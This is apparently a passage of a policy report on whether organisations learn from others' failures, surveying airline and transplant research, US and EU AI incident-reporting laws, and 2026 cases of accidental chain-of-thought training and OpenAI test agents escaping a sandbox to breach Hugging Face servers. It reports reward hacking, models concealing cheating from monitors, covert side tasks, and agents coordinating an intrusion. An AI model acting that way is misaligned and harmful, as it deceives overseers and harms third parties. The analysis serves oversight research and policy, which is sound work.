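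In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) looked for the same pattern among American airlines. They put the risk of death at 0.003 per 100 million passengers, so airlines now have few accidents to learn from and also need to learn from near misses. Their definition of near misses, as quoted by Georgetown University, covers events that "could have been worse but for the intervention of good fortune".

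Airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents, but improved after near misses only when the danger was obvious, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016). Madsen told the newspaper that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry, but that those that look harmless may be "slipping through the cracks".

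Given this finding, other firms will probably ignore a disclosure that describes a near miss as a minor event with no consequences. They are more likely to check their own systems if the disclosure explains how close the event came to causing harm.

Banks seem to have done better. Dahlin and colleagues describe a 2007 study by Kim and Miner, who used ratings to identify banks that had nearly failed. Other banks learned more from these than from banks that had collapsed. A bank that recovers can explain what went wrong and how it recovered, while a failed bank disappears and its competitors forget it. Perhaps near misses are easier to learn from when the firm had to do something difficult to survive than when it was just lucky.

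### What these studies cannot show about cause

A fall in accidents after a failure does not prove that other firms learned from it. An airline that installed the ground-warning device the FAA required after TWA 514 would have become safer even if nobody there had read the accident report. A statistical study might record this as learning from TWA's failure, which would be true of the FAA but not necessarily of the airline.

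Changes in how people classify accidents can have a similar effect. Haunschild and Sullivan saw pilot errors decline in their data but could not tell whether pilots were making fewer mistakes or investigators had become less inclined to blame them.

The statistics themselves also have a problem. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tested the usual method, which predicts each new failure from the number of past successes and failures, on random data. Each simulation produced 1,000 successes and failures with a constant 1 per cent chance of failure, so there was nothing to learn. The method should have found no effect, but it reached that correct result in less than 1 per cent of 1,000 simulations.

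The method goes wrong partly because of how it groups the data. One group, for example, contains all the launches an organisation makes after its second failure, up to and including its third. Every launch in this group except the last must be a success, because the group ends as soon as a launch fails. Failure therefore always comes after a run of successes, which makes success appear to raise the chance of failure. But the real chance of failure never changes, so the method has to offset this false effect with a second one, in which past failures appear to make failure less likely.

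A second fault makes these false effects look more certain than they are. Old results stay in the running totals permanently, so chance differences build up over time, and the standard tests of statistical significance no longer apply.

The same paper then used records of American liver transplants, counting a patient's death within a day as a failure. The usual method again suggested that hospitals learned from failure, but the effect was only about half as large as the one it found in random data. The paper's preferred method, which uses only recent operations and does not count successes, showed no sign of learning. It estimated that a death within a day was about 70 per cent more likely if the hospital's previous transplant patient had also died within a day, though that estimate is very uncertain.

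*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists the studies of airlines, railroads and rockets among those that used similar methods, but does not claim to refute them, since each one's method differs from the standard one in ways that might reduce the problem. The criticism looks most serious for the rocket study, because the standard method also produces its two main conclusions, that organizations learn from failure and become complacent after success, when applied to random data. It is probably less serious for Haunschild and Sullivan, who counted only the previous three years of events and gave the older ones less weight.

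Researchers could get better evidence by tracing particular warnings. They could record when a firm received a warning, whether it searched for the fault, what it found and what it changed, then compare that firm with similar firms that had not received the warning. The near-miss systems already produce some evidence of this kind, but only for single cases. For example, one of NASA's notices led the FAA to correct a chart.

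### How far AI developers resemble these industries

Frontier AI developers, like the larger airlines, use similar methods to one another and can afford staff to study other companies' incidents. Haunschild and Sullivan thought that airlines with varied fleets might learn more from outside the company partly because they were more likely to have departments for this.

But there are only a few frontier developers, compared with 310 airlines. If five developers read a disclosure and three later had fewer incidents, nobody could tell whether the disclosure helped, particularly if all five had changed their models and tests in the meantime.

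Crashes, derailments and failed launches are also hard to hide. A University of Colorado Denver news release on the rocket study (2010) describes launch failures this way, so researchers could count nearly all of them. An AI developer may hold the only record of a fault in its training or testing, and we can learn very little from research on public accidents about whether it will look for the fault or disclose it.

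AI testing may also produce many "spurious successes", Dahlin and colleagues' term for good results that people get despite doing something wrong. If a model leaves its sandbox during a test and still completes the task, its score may look normal. Dahlin and colleagues argue that organisations learn more slowly where such results are common, because they have no reason to examine the process when the outcome is good.

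The railroad research suggests that AI developers would learn more if an independent investigator examined incidents and told other developers what to check. No such investigator exists for AI yet. Anthropic's review in July 2026 shows that a developer can act without one, but the OpenAI incident that prompted it was dramatic and the danger was obvious. Those are also the conditions in which airlines learn from near misses.

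## Sharing and reporting rules for AI incidents before mid-2026

Before the summer of 2026, neither American nor EU law plainly required an AI developer to search its own records after another developer found a fault. Developers could read public databases of incidents, and some had agreed to warn each other privately. New laws required them to report certain incidents to governments, but the laws mostly covered severe harm, and the officials who received the reports had no duty to pass on the lessons.

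### Databases built from news reports

The AI Incident Database, the best-known public collection, opened in 2020. By April 2024 it held more than 2,000 reports, many of them news stories about the same events.

News stories rarely contain what an engineer needs for a technical review. In 2023, for example, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. Engineers at other developers already knew that models did this. The coverage did not include how OpenAI had trained the model or whether its tests had caught the same behaviour, so engineers had nothing specific to look for in their own records.

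The databases also missed most incidents inside AI developers. A journalist cannot report that a model escaped from a sandbox unless the developer, an employee or a victim discloses it. The databases are more useful for showing which kinds of harm reach the public.

### The 2024 proposal for responsible reporting

Noam Kolt and nine other researchers, some of them at Google DeepMind, proposed a more direct system in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Developers would tell governments how they build and use their models, including their plans for training runs, and would share information about risks, incidents and safeguards with governments, other developers and independent experts.

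The incident reports would include near misses. An appendix on cybersecurity also lists cases in which someone uses a model to enter a network without authorisation, which are similar to the 2026 test incidents.

The proposal tries to make participation worthwhile in three ways:

- A developer would receive other developers' reports only if it contributed its own.
- Reports to other developers could leave out the name of the company involved, while governments would see it.
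- Developers could pay a deposit when they joined and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith.

Kolt and colleagues concede that readers could sometimes guess the developer from the tests it ran.

An incident report would describe the dangerous behaviour but leave out the model's design, data and training methods to protect trade secrets. Leaving these out is reasonable if a customer misused the model. But if the fault lies in the training method, the report would omit what other developers need to check.

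The proposal expects developers to use each other's risk reports to revise their safety policies, emergency plans and customer checks. It does not require them to test their own models for a reported risk, though a careful developer would presumably do so before deciding what to revise.

### What Frontier Model Forum members agreed to share

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an information-sharing agreement. The members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the agreement did not include xAI, Mistral or the Chinese developers.

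The agreement covers flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. For example, if one member discovers a phrase that makes its model ignore its safeguards, it can tell the others, who can try the phrase on their own models within hours. This amounts to a small retrospective review. But the public does not see the warnings or what the recipients do about them.

Competition law limits what members can safely tell each other. American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a court may treat an exchange of prices or product plans as evidence of such an agreement. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break the law. That guidance fits a description of an attack on a model fairly well, but it fits an account of a training accident less well, because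 the account may reveal how a competitor trains an unreleased model and when it might be ready. A cautious lawyer would remove those details, which might leave the account too vague to use.

### The California experts' case for reporting

An executive order by President Biden required developers to give the federal government safety test results for their largest models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, which left such requirements largely to the states.

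California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended "adverse event reporting", a term from medicine for collecting accounts of harm after a product goes on sale. It argued that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm, so governments need to learn what goes wrong once many people use a model.

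They also argued that such a system would not require a new AI regulator. If reports showed that a chatbot was recommending dangerous doses of medicine, for example, a health regulator might already have the power to act. If no agency had that power, the reports would reveal the gap.

This is a good argument for monitoring products, but it applies less to faults that developers find in training or testing, before a model has any customers. The experts also addressed secrecy inside developers by recommending protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models.

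Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the law's reporting system is meant to ensure that the state tracks severe events and deals with them promptly.

### What the laws require

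The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. They must report any "critical safety incident", which means one of four events:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), changes them or removes them without authorisation, and this results in death or injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
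- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke the deception.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also provide expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

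New York and Illinois use the same four events. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) then rewrote it to match California's law more closely. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

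The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets specific deadlines for these reports. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

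| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 | Since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| What developers must report | Critical safety incidents | Same as California | Same as California | Deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; violations of fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches |
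| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after having good reason to believe that an incident occurred | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
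| Do near misses count? | Only some cases of deception | Only some cases of deception | Only some cases of deception | Not alone, but reports on an incident must include related patterns, such as near misses |
| Does internal testing count? | Yes, if the event meets the definition | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | Apparently, since the code covers development |
| Are reports confidential? | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests | Yes, under the Act's confidentiality rules |
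| Must lessons reach other developers? | No; anonymised yearly report to the governor and legislature from 2027 | No; similar report from 2028 | No; similar report from 2029 | No, but an incident at one developer can require another to reassess its model |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

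All three states also require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Their fines for failing to report apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market in August 2025 into line with the EU AI Act.

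### Which events count

The definitions matter more than the deadlines, because no deadline applies until an event qualifies. The rules seem to treat four invented cases as follows. In the first, nobody is hurt, the damage is far below $1 billion and the model does not deceive its developer.

| Event | Three state laws | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| A model under test breaks into a real company and copies customer data | No report | Probably a report within 5 days |
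| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No report | A report within 5 days |
| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring during ordinary work, but does no damage | A report, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Probably no report |
| A training error makes a model's chain of thought less reliable | No report | No report |

Under these state laws, a developer need not report the theft of a model's weights until it results in death or injury, even though the thief could run the model without any safeguards. SB 53 also counts thefts that cause property damage as critical safety incidents in its whistleblower protections, but not in its reporting duty.

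The first EU answer is uncertain because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident lists harms such as death and property damage but not cybersecurity breaches. The code includes these breaches, but the Act's definition takes priority if the two conflict. A developer could therefore argue that it has no duty to report a break-in that damaged nothing.

The rules also differ in how easily a developer can delay reporting. In California, the 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer could argue that it hasn't discovered one until its investigation ends. In New York and Illinois, the reporting period begins once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. None of these states requires developers to look for such facts.

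The EU code does more to preserve evidence. Samwald and colleagues warn that information about an incident may be scattered or overwritten by the time a developer notices the problem, so signatories must set up ways to track and document it beforehand. Signatories must keep the documentation for at least five years. These records could help with a later review, though the code does not clearly require developers to keep transcripts of every ordinary test.

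### Burden and exposure

Hochul objected that the original RAISE Act would impose "broad compliance obligations" without enough detail, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The firm advises developers to set up a process that can distinguish a technical bug from a critical safety incident in time to meet New York's 72-hour deadline. This could be hard, since engineers may need more than three days to work out what a model did.

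In the American states, an incident report needs the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short, plain description. The states' reporting forms also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer could write such a report in an afternoon, but another developer could learn very little from it. Reports under the EU code cover much more, including the chain of events, the model's inputs and outputs, and an analysis of the root cause. Signatories must update the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

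A developer that operates in many jurisdictions may have to report one incident to several governments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the state laws as using the same core template, which reduces this burden. Each law also allows the state to accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule instead, although New York would still require copies. Illinois would accept a federal rule only if it also required independent audits, which Illinois will require every year from 2028.

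The Trump administration wants to replace state rules with a single, lighter national standard. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) notes that Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week after Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. The order alone cannot repeal those laws, but it directs federal agencies to challenge them.

Another objection is that a report can expose weaknesses to attackers, competitors and people who want to sue. The states mainly respond by keeping reports out of public records. California's legislators argued that publication could threaten public safety or hinder the response to an incident. But the states give the reports no privilege in court, so a plaintiff could still try to obtain one from the developer. The EU code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm act legal doubts in *Serious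 incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that this will always hold in practice.

Kolt and colleagues raise the more serious problem that some developers may test less rigorously if they must disclose the results of safety tests. The state laws reduce this risk by defining reportable events narrowly, but this also lets many useful findings go unreported. A safe harbour could reduce the risk without narrowing the definition, and Kolt and colleagues suggest copying those in environmental and financial regulation. None of the three states adopted a safe harbour for developers that report incidents.

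### How a lesson could reach another developer

California's yearly reports will probably be little use to engineers, because the state must anonymise and combine the incidents and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or cybersecurity. With so few developers, it can hardly describe any one incident in detail. State officials may pass the original reports to other government bodies, but the laws have no provision for sending them to other developers.

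The EU code comes closest to requiring a developer to respond to someone else's failure. Signatories must repeat their full risk assessment of a model and give the AI Office the updated report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for the model's safety no longer holds. The code's examples of such grounds include a serious incident or near miss involving "a similar model", which can be a competitor's model with much the same capabilities, tendencies and access to tools.

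If one signatory discloses that its model broke out of a sandbox, another signatory with a similar model would have to consider whether its own safety case still holds. Searching its old test transcripts would be an obvious way to check, but the code does not mention such a search, and it allows "a reasonable amount of time" for the update. The second developer also makes the first judgement about whether the incident matters to its own model. The NRC's 2001 bulletin on cracked tubes gave the operators who received it much less discretion, requiring them to answer within 30 days.

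The AI Office could make the code work more like an NRC bulletin by removing the identifying details from one developer's report and using it to warn the other signatories. The code does not require the office to do this, but signatories must take account of relevant information the office sends them when they identify a model's risks.

New York's amended RAISE Act similarly lets the state's new AI office consider further rules on information after a critical safety incident and on plans for sharing it. The office could use this power to make developers explain how they will warn each other, but it doesn't have to.

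## Accidental training on model reasoning at three developers, 2026

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each disclosed that they had accidentally let a model's chain of thought influence its training. Anthropic published its account on 7 April, OpenAI on 7 May and Google on 13 October. The public evidence shows that Anthropic's disclosure came first, but not that it prompted the other two. None of the American or EU incident rules seems to have required these disclosures.

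### Why developers try not to train on the reasoning

A developer can have a second model, called a monitor, read a model's chain of thought and look for plans to cheat. OpenAI tried this on a model that had to complete a partly written program so that it passed a set of tests. The model sometimes subverted the tests to earn a high score instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. The monitor had access to the model's reasoning, actions and final answers, and was very good at flagging these attempts.

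A model whose score drops whenever its reasoning mentions cheating may learn to stop mentioning it while still cheating. Suppose a model writes that it will delete a failing test, and then deletes it. If the grader penalises that sentence, the model can raise its score either by leaving the test alone or by deleting it without saying so, and training may reinforce either change. In March 2025 OpenAI reported, in a passage thezvi quotes in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, that penalising such reasoning did not eliminate misbehaviour and could teach a model to hide its intent. OpenAI recommended that developers not put strong pressure on the reasoning of frontier models.

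A developer can create this pressure by accident if the grader's input includes the reasoning. A language model grader may mark down an answer because the reasoning behind it sounds dishonest, while a simple program that compares a number with the correct one will probably give the same score regardless of the reasoning. The damage therefore depends on how often the grader receives the reasoning and how much the reasoning changes the score.

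### Anthropic's error in three Claude models

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. The report discloses that a technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the model's chain of thought in about 8 per cent of reinforcement-learning episodes (single attempts at a training task). The affected tasks were operating a computer through its screen, office work and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, the immediate predecessor of Mythos Preview.

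Anthropic does not explain how its staff found the error, and it states in a footnote that it removed some content from the description to protect intellectual property. Another developer could still learn from the description to look for any training environment that passes the model's reasoning to the grader.

Anthropic did not know how much the error had changed the model. It thought the error might have affected the model's ability to reason without writing its thoughts down, or to keep secrets while it worked. Anthropic tested both abilities but could not isolate the error's effect.

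To test for hidden reasoning, Anthropic replaced the model's written reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. If the exact wording had contained hidden, useful information, the paraphrase would have removed it and the model would have solved fewer problems. Its performance did not drop. This is good evidence that the model's reasoning on mathematics problems contained no secret code, but the test would not detect an embarrassing thought that the model left out of its written reasoning.

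Anthropic tested the model's ability to act secretly with SHADE-Arena, in which the model must complete a side task without a monitor noticing. In attempts with long chains of thought, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 0 per cent for earlier models. The training error cannot easily explain this rise, because Opus 4.6 had the same error and had no such rise. But Anthropic had no correctly trained version of Mythos Preview for comparison, so it could not rule out that the error contributed. On a second test of this kind, Mythos Preview did about as well as its predecessor.

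Anthropic concluded that it had moderate confidence in its monitoring in most situations. It relied on the claim that a model needs to write out its reasoning to do complicated work, and so would find it hard to carry out a complicated plan in secret. This is a weaker claim than that the written reasoning is complete, which Anthropic had never relied on heavily because earlier studies had found that models often leave out unflattering information.

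### Criticism of Anthropic's processes

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought), from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, objected mainly that this had happened before. An earlier technical error had exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01 per cent of samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had noticed that exposure but missed a far larger one in the same model. It had also exposed the reasoning of an older model, Claude Opus 4, apparently because it had not made clear whether staff should avoid doing so.

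Redwood argued that Anthropic could have caught the larger error with little effort by checking 100 random examples of what the grader received. If 8 per cent of episodes contain the error, the chance that all 100 examples are clean is 0.92^100, or about 0.02 per cent, so the check would almost certainly have worked, provided the person doing it knew that the reasoning should not be there. The same check would have only about a 1 per cent chance of catching an error in 0.01 per cent of episodes. Redwood estimated that noticing the larger error in the earlier models would have taken one person a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of weeks of work.

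These estimates come from outsiders, and Redwood called its own account of events inside Anthropic wild speculation. It guessed that many teams were building training environments and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It acknowledged that Anthropic's case for the model's safety did not depend much on the chain of thought, and it did not treat the errors as typical of the company's safety work. It was concerned that a developer that cannot reliably carry out its own training plan may draw false confidence from its safety tests, which would be much more dangerous with more capable models.

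Anthropic had already conceded much of this, writing in its risk update that errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". The disagreement is mostly about how urgently Anthropic needed to improve.

Redwood Research also praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its own models' reasoning out of training. It had heard that OpenAI staff worked hard on this, and it noted that OpenAI's models often wrote openly about their plans to misbehave. OpenAI then disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake, which well-informed outsiders had been unable to detect from the models' behaviour.

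### OpenAI's search of its past training

OpenAI had built a system that automatically detects training on the chain of thought, and used it to scan earlier training runs. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the scan showed that graders had received the reasoning in some of the training of several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of episodes, though Redwood was unsure whether this referred to all of the model's reinforcement learning or only part of it.

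Redwood does not describe how the detector recognises an exposure. In its earlier post about Anthropic, Redwood suggested one method that works on old records. The developer takes a random sample of past episodes, changes only the reasoning, and has the grader score them again. Graders can give slightly different scores to identical work, so the developer also measures that variation. If changing the reasoning moves the scores by more than this, the grader must be receiving the reasoning. The method would miss a grader that receives the reasoning but doesn't use it. The developer could catch that case by inspecting the grader's input.

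OpenAI then looked for damage in four ways:

- It compared the scores of graders that could see the reasoning with those of graders that could not. They agreed about as often as two graders that could not see it but had slightly different instructions.
- It measured how easily a monitor could detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning at different stages of training. This score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages.
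- It repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the same score. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- It deliberately put pressure on the reasoning in several experiments. The properties it measured did not change, although all but one of the experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model.

OpenAI concluded that the accident was unlikely to have done much damage. It has published data and code for many of its tests of how well a monitor can read a model's reasoning, so other developers can run those tests on their own models.

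### What Redwood accepted and doubted

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues there had seen an early draft and discussed it with OpenAI staff. In its review, Redwood estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the accident had raised about deploying the models. If the reasoning had strongly influenced the graders, OpenAI's tests would probably have shown it.

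The remaining doubt is whether the training suppressed rare thoughts. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1 per cent of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers its score only in those. If 1.5 per cent of all episodes were affected, this would happen in about 15 episodes in a million. (The review's figure is ten times higher because of an arithmetic error.) The model might learn to stop mentioning the wish without any change in the rest of its reasoning or in OpenAI's general measures. Redwood estimated a roughly 3 per cent chance that the accident had suppressed such evidence. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought the example unlikely but could not share their reasons.

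OpenAI's comparison of graders could not rule this out. Two graders with different instructions might already disagree on, say, 3 per cent of episodes, which would hide an extra 1 per cent of disagreement caused by the reasoning. Redwood suggested a more sensitive measure. OpenAI could average the scores over many versions of the instructions, take the difference between the averages for graders that see the reasoning and those that don't, and divide it by the normal spread of the scores. This would indicate how much of the reward depended on the reasoning.

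Even a tiny dependence of the reward on the model's reasoning might matter in a very large training run. Redwood assumed that if the reasoning moves the reward by one ten-thousandth of its normal spread, then 10 million episodes change the reasoning about as much as 1,000 episodes in which the reward depends only on the reasoning. Redwood knew of no strong evidence against this assumption, though OpenAI's engineers probably know more. OpenAI had not published the size of its training runs, which is commercially sensitive, so outsiders could not complete the calculation.

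A model that had learned to hide a bad motive might still reveal a harmful plan in its reasoning. If it needed to reason through an attack on a computer system, for example, a monitor would probably still see the steps. Redwood therefore thought the accident had harmed researchers' ability to learn about the models' motives more than their ability to stop a dangerous action.

OpenAI edited its post to answer the most important questions Redwood had raised, which made the review more useful than a comment after publication. But much of the case still depended on trusting OpenAI. Redwood wrote that the post would be "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who assumed the company was selecting evidence in its own favour.

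Redwood also warned of other threats to readable reasoning. Developers train new models partly on text from older ones, so a new model may inherit an old model's habit of leaving things out. Rewarding a model for polite, inoffensive answers may also make its reasoning more guarded, even if the grader never sees the reasoning. Redwood thought either effect could plausibly be larger than the effect of OpenAI's accident. But it repeated its criticism of Anthropic's processes and extended it to AI companies generally, arguing that companies must learn to prevent such mistakes before they affect several released models.

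### Google's case and the clearest evidence of harm

Google's case involved a small training run that did not produce a released model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong.

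During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, while words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in its reasoning. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

Suppose the model had committed 100 hacks at the start, and the number then rose to 126, in line with the signs of hacking in its solutions. It would have failed to mention 11 of the first 100 and about 46 of the later 126. With a monitor that counted hacking-related words, the problem would have appeared to shrink, although the number of unmentioned hacks had quadrupled.

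Google also had a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned its hacks at roughly the same rate throughout. This makes Google's evidence about cause stronger than Anthropic's, although it comes from one small run and one comparison.

Google's and OpenAI's results are compatible. Google's penalty targeted shortcuts, which gave a model a direct incentive to stop mentioning them, whereas the reasoning seemed to have hardly any effect on OpenAI's graders. Still, Google's result shows that accidental pressure can cause the harm that OpenAI looked for and did not find.

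Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, is unusually good at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test for it did not yet exist. A model with this skill could more easily mislead a monitor. There is no evidence that accidental training caused this skill, but the example shows why a developer may need to retest old models when a new test becomes available.

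### Did one disclosure prompt the next?

OpenAI published its account 30 days after Anthropic. The two companies had made nearly the same mistake, and OpenAI searched its past training for that mistake, as a company would after reading about a competitor's error. Redwood's public praise of OpenAI may have given staff another reason to check whether they deserved it.

But OpenAI also had its own reasons to look. It had warned against training on the chain of thought a year earlier, and its researchers had worked extensively on measuring whether monitors could read it. Redwood Research attributes the discovery to the new detection system and mentions Anthropic's error only for comparison. The review doesn't include when or why OpenAI began building the system. If work started before 7 April, Anthropic's disclosure cannot have prompted it, though it might still have led OpenAI to finish sooner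 or scan more of its old runs.

The amount of work also makes a quick reaction less likely. Redwood saw a draft about a week before it published its review. If the review came out at about the same time as OpenAI's post, OpenAI would have had only about three weeks after Anthropic's disclosure to build the detector, scan its records, repeat a training run and write up the results. It could have done some of this earlier for other purposes.

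The timing alone is weak evidence of a connection between the two disclosures. If OpenAI was going to disclose its error within a year of Anthropic's disclosure anyway, and every day was equally likely, it had about an 8 per cent chance of doing so within the first 30 days. That is low enough to make a connection worth considering, but such coincidences are common in a field where developers publish often.

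A shared influence could also have led both companies to look. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment, run from 16 February to 16 March, of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Questions from an outside evaluator could have prompted several developers to review their training records at about the same time, but there is no direct evidence that the assessment led to either discovery.

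Anthropic's example may have influenced OpenAI's decision to publish, even if it did not influence the search. The first developer to admit a mistake cannot be sure how people will react. Redwood had criticised Anthropic sharply but had also thanked it for being open, so OpenAI could expect similar treatment. OpenAI could also point out that a competitor had made the same mistake.

The case for a link is even weaker for Google, which published six months after Anthropic and five months after OpenAI. In the passage Cheng quotes, Google says it analysed an existing run to estimate the effect of training on the chain of thought. Google may have chosen that question because of the earlier disclosures, or because it was preparing a long safety report for a new model and wanted to explain its own policy.

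Developers could settle such questions by publishing when a search began and what prompted it. Anthropic did this in July 2026, when it reviewed its security tests after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face.

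## The Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's review of its own tests, July to September 2026

Anthropic's review of its security tests in July 2026 is the clearest case of one developer's disclosure leading another to search its own records. Anthropic says it found intrusions that it had not noticed before. It also missed one, and within six weeks it had withdrawn its first explanation of why the intrusions happened.

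### From the break-in to Anthropic's disclosure

In early July OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a given software flaw into a working attack. It ran many copies of its models as agents, which carry out long tasks by issuing their own commands. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and offline, but some agents found flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software, and used the service to exchange messages and reach the internet. There they found publicly exposed login credentials of Hugging Face users. They used these credentials and some further flaws to run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copy some private data and code, according to OpenAI's August technical report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages,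 about 700 of which joined the attack.

The companies' own accounts give these dates:

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | OpenAI's agents reach the internet from the ExploitGym tests |
| 11 to 13 | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems |
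| 20 | OpenAI connects this activity with the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 23 | Anthropic begins its search and stops all its cybersecurity tests |
| 24 | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
| 27 | Anthropic sends notices to its testing vendor and the three affected organisations |
| 30 | Anthropic discloses the incidents |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) already described an intrusion that an autonomous AI system had carried out from start to finish. But eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that Hugging Face did not yet know which model had been used, or whether it was hosted by a company or one that anyone can download. Another developer could easily have assumed from the notice that criminals were responsible. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI (2026) disclosed that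 the attacker had come from a developer's own test, which made the incident relevant to other developers' tests.

### Whether OpenAI knew before Hugging Face spoke

OpenAI recognised its role only after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the breach. By OpenAI's account, it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. The alert two days later was about agents breaking into other parts of OpenAI's research systems, and staff saw no link to Hugging Face at first.

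On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored online, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same online storage account.

Hugging Face's notice did not trigger the alert, so OpenAI would probably have found the credentials and contacted the company anyway. But Hugging Face's investigation let the two companies confirm the connection that day. By then, nine days had passed since the agents first broke in, and Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI, according to The Decoder.

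### The warnings OpenAI missed

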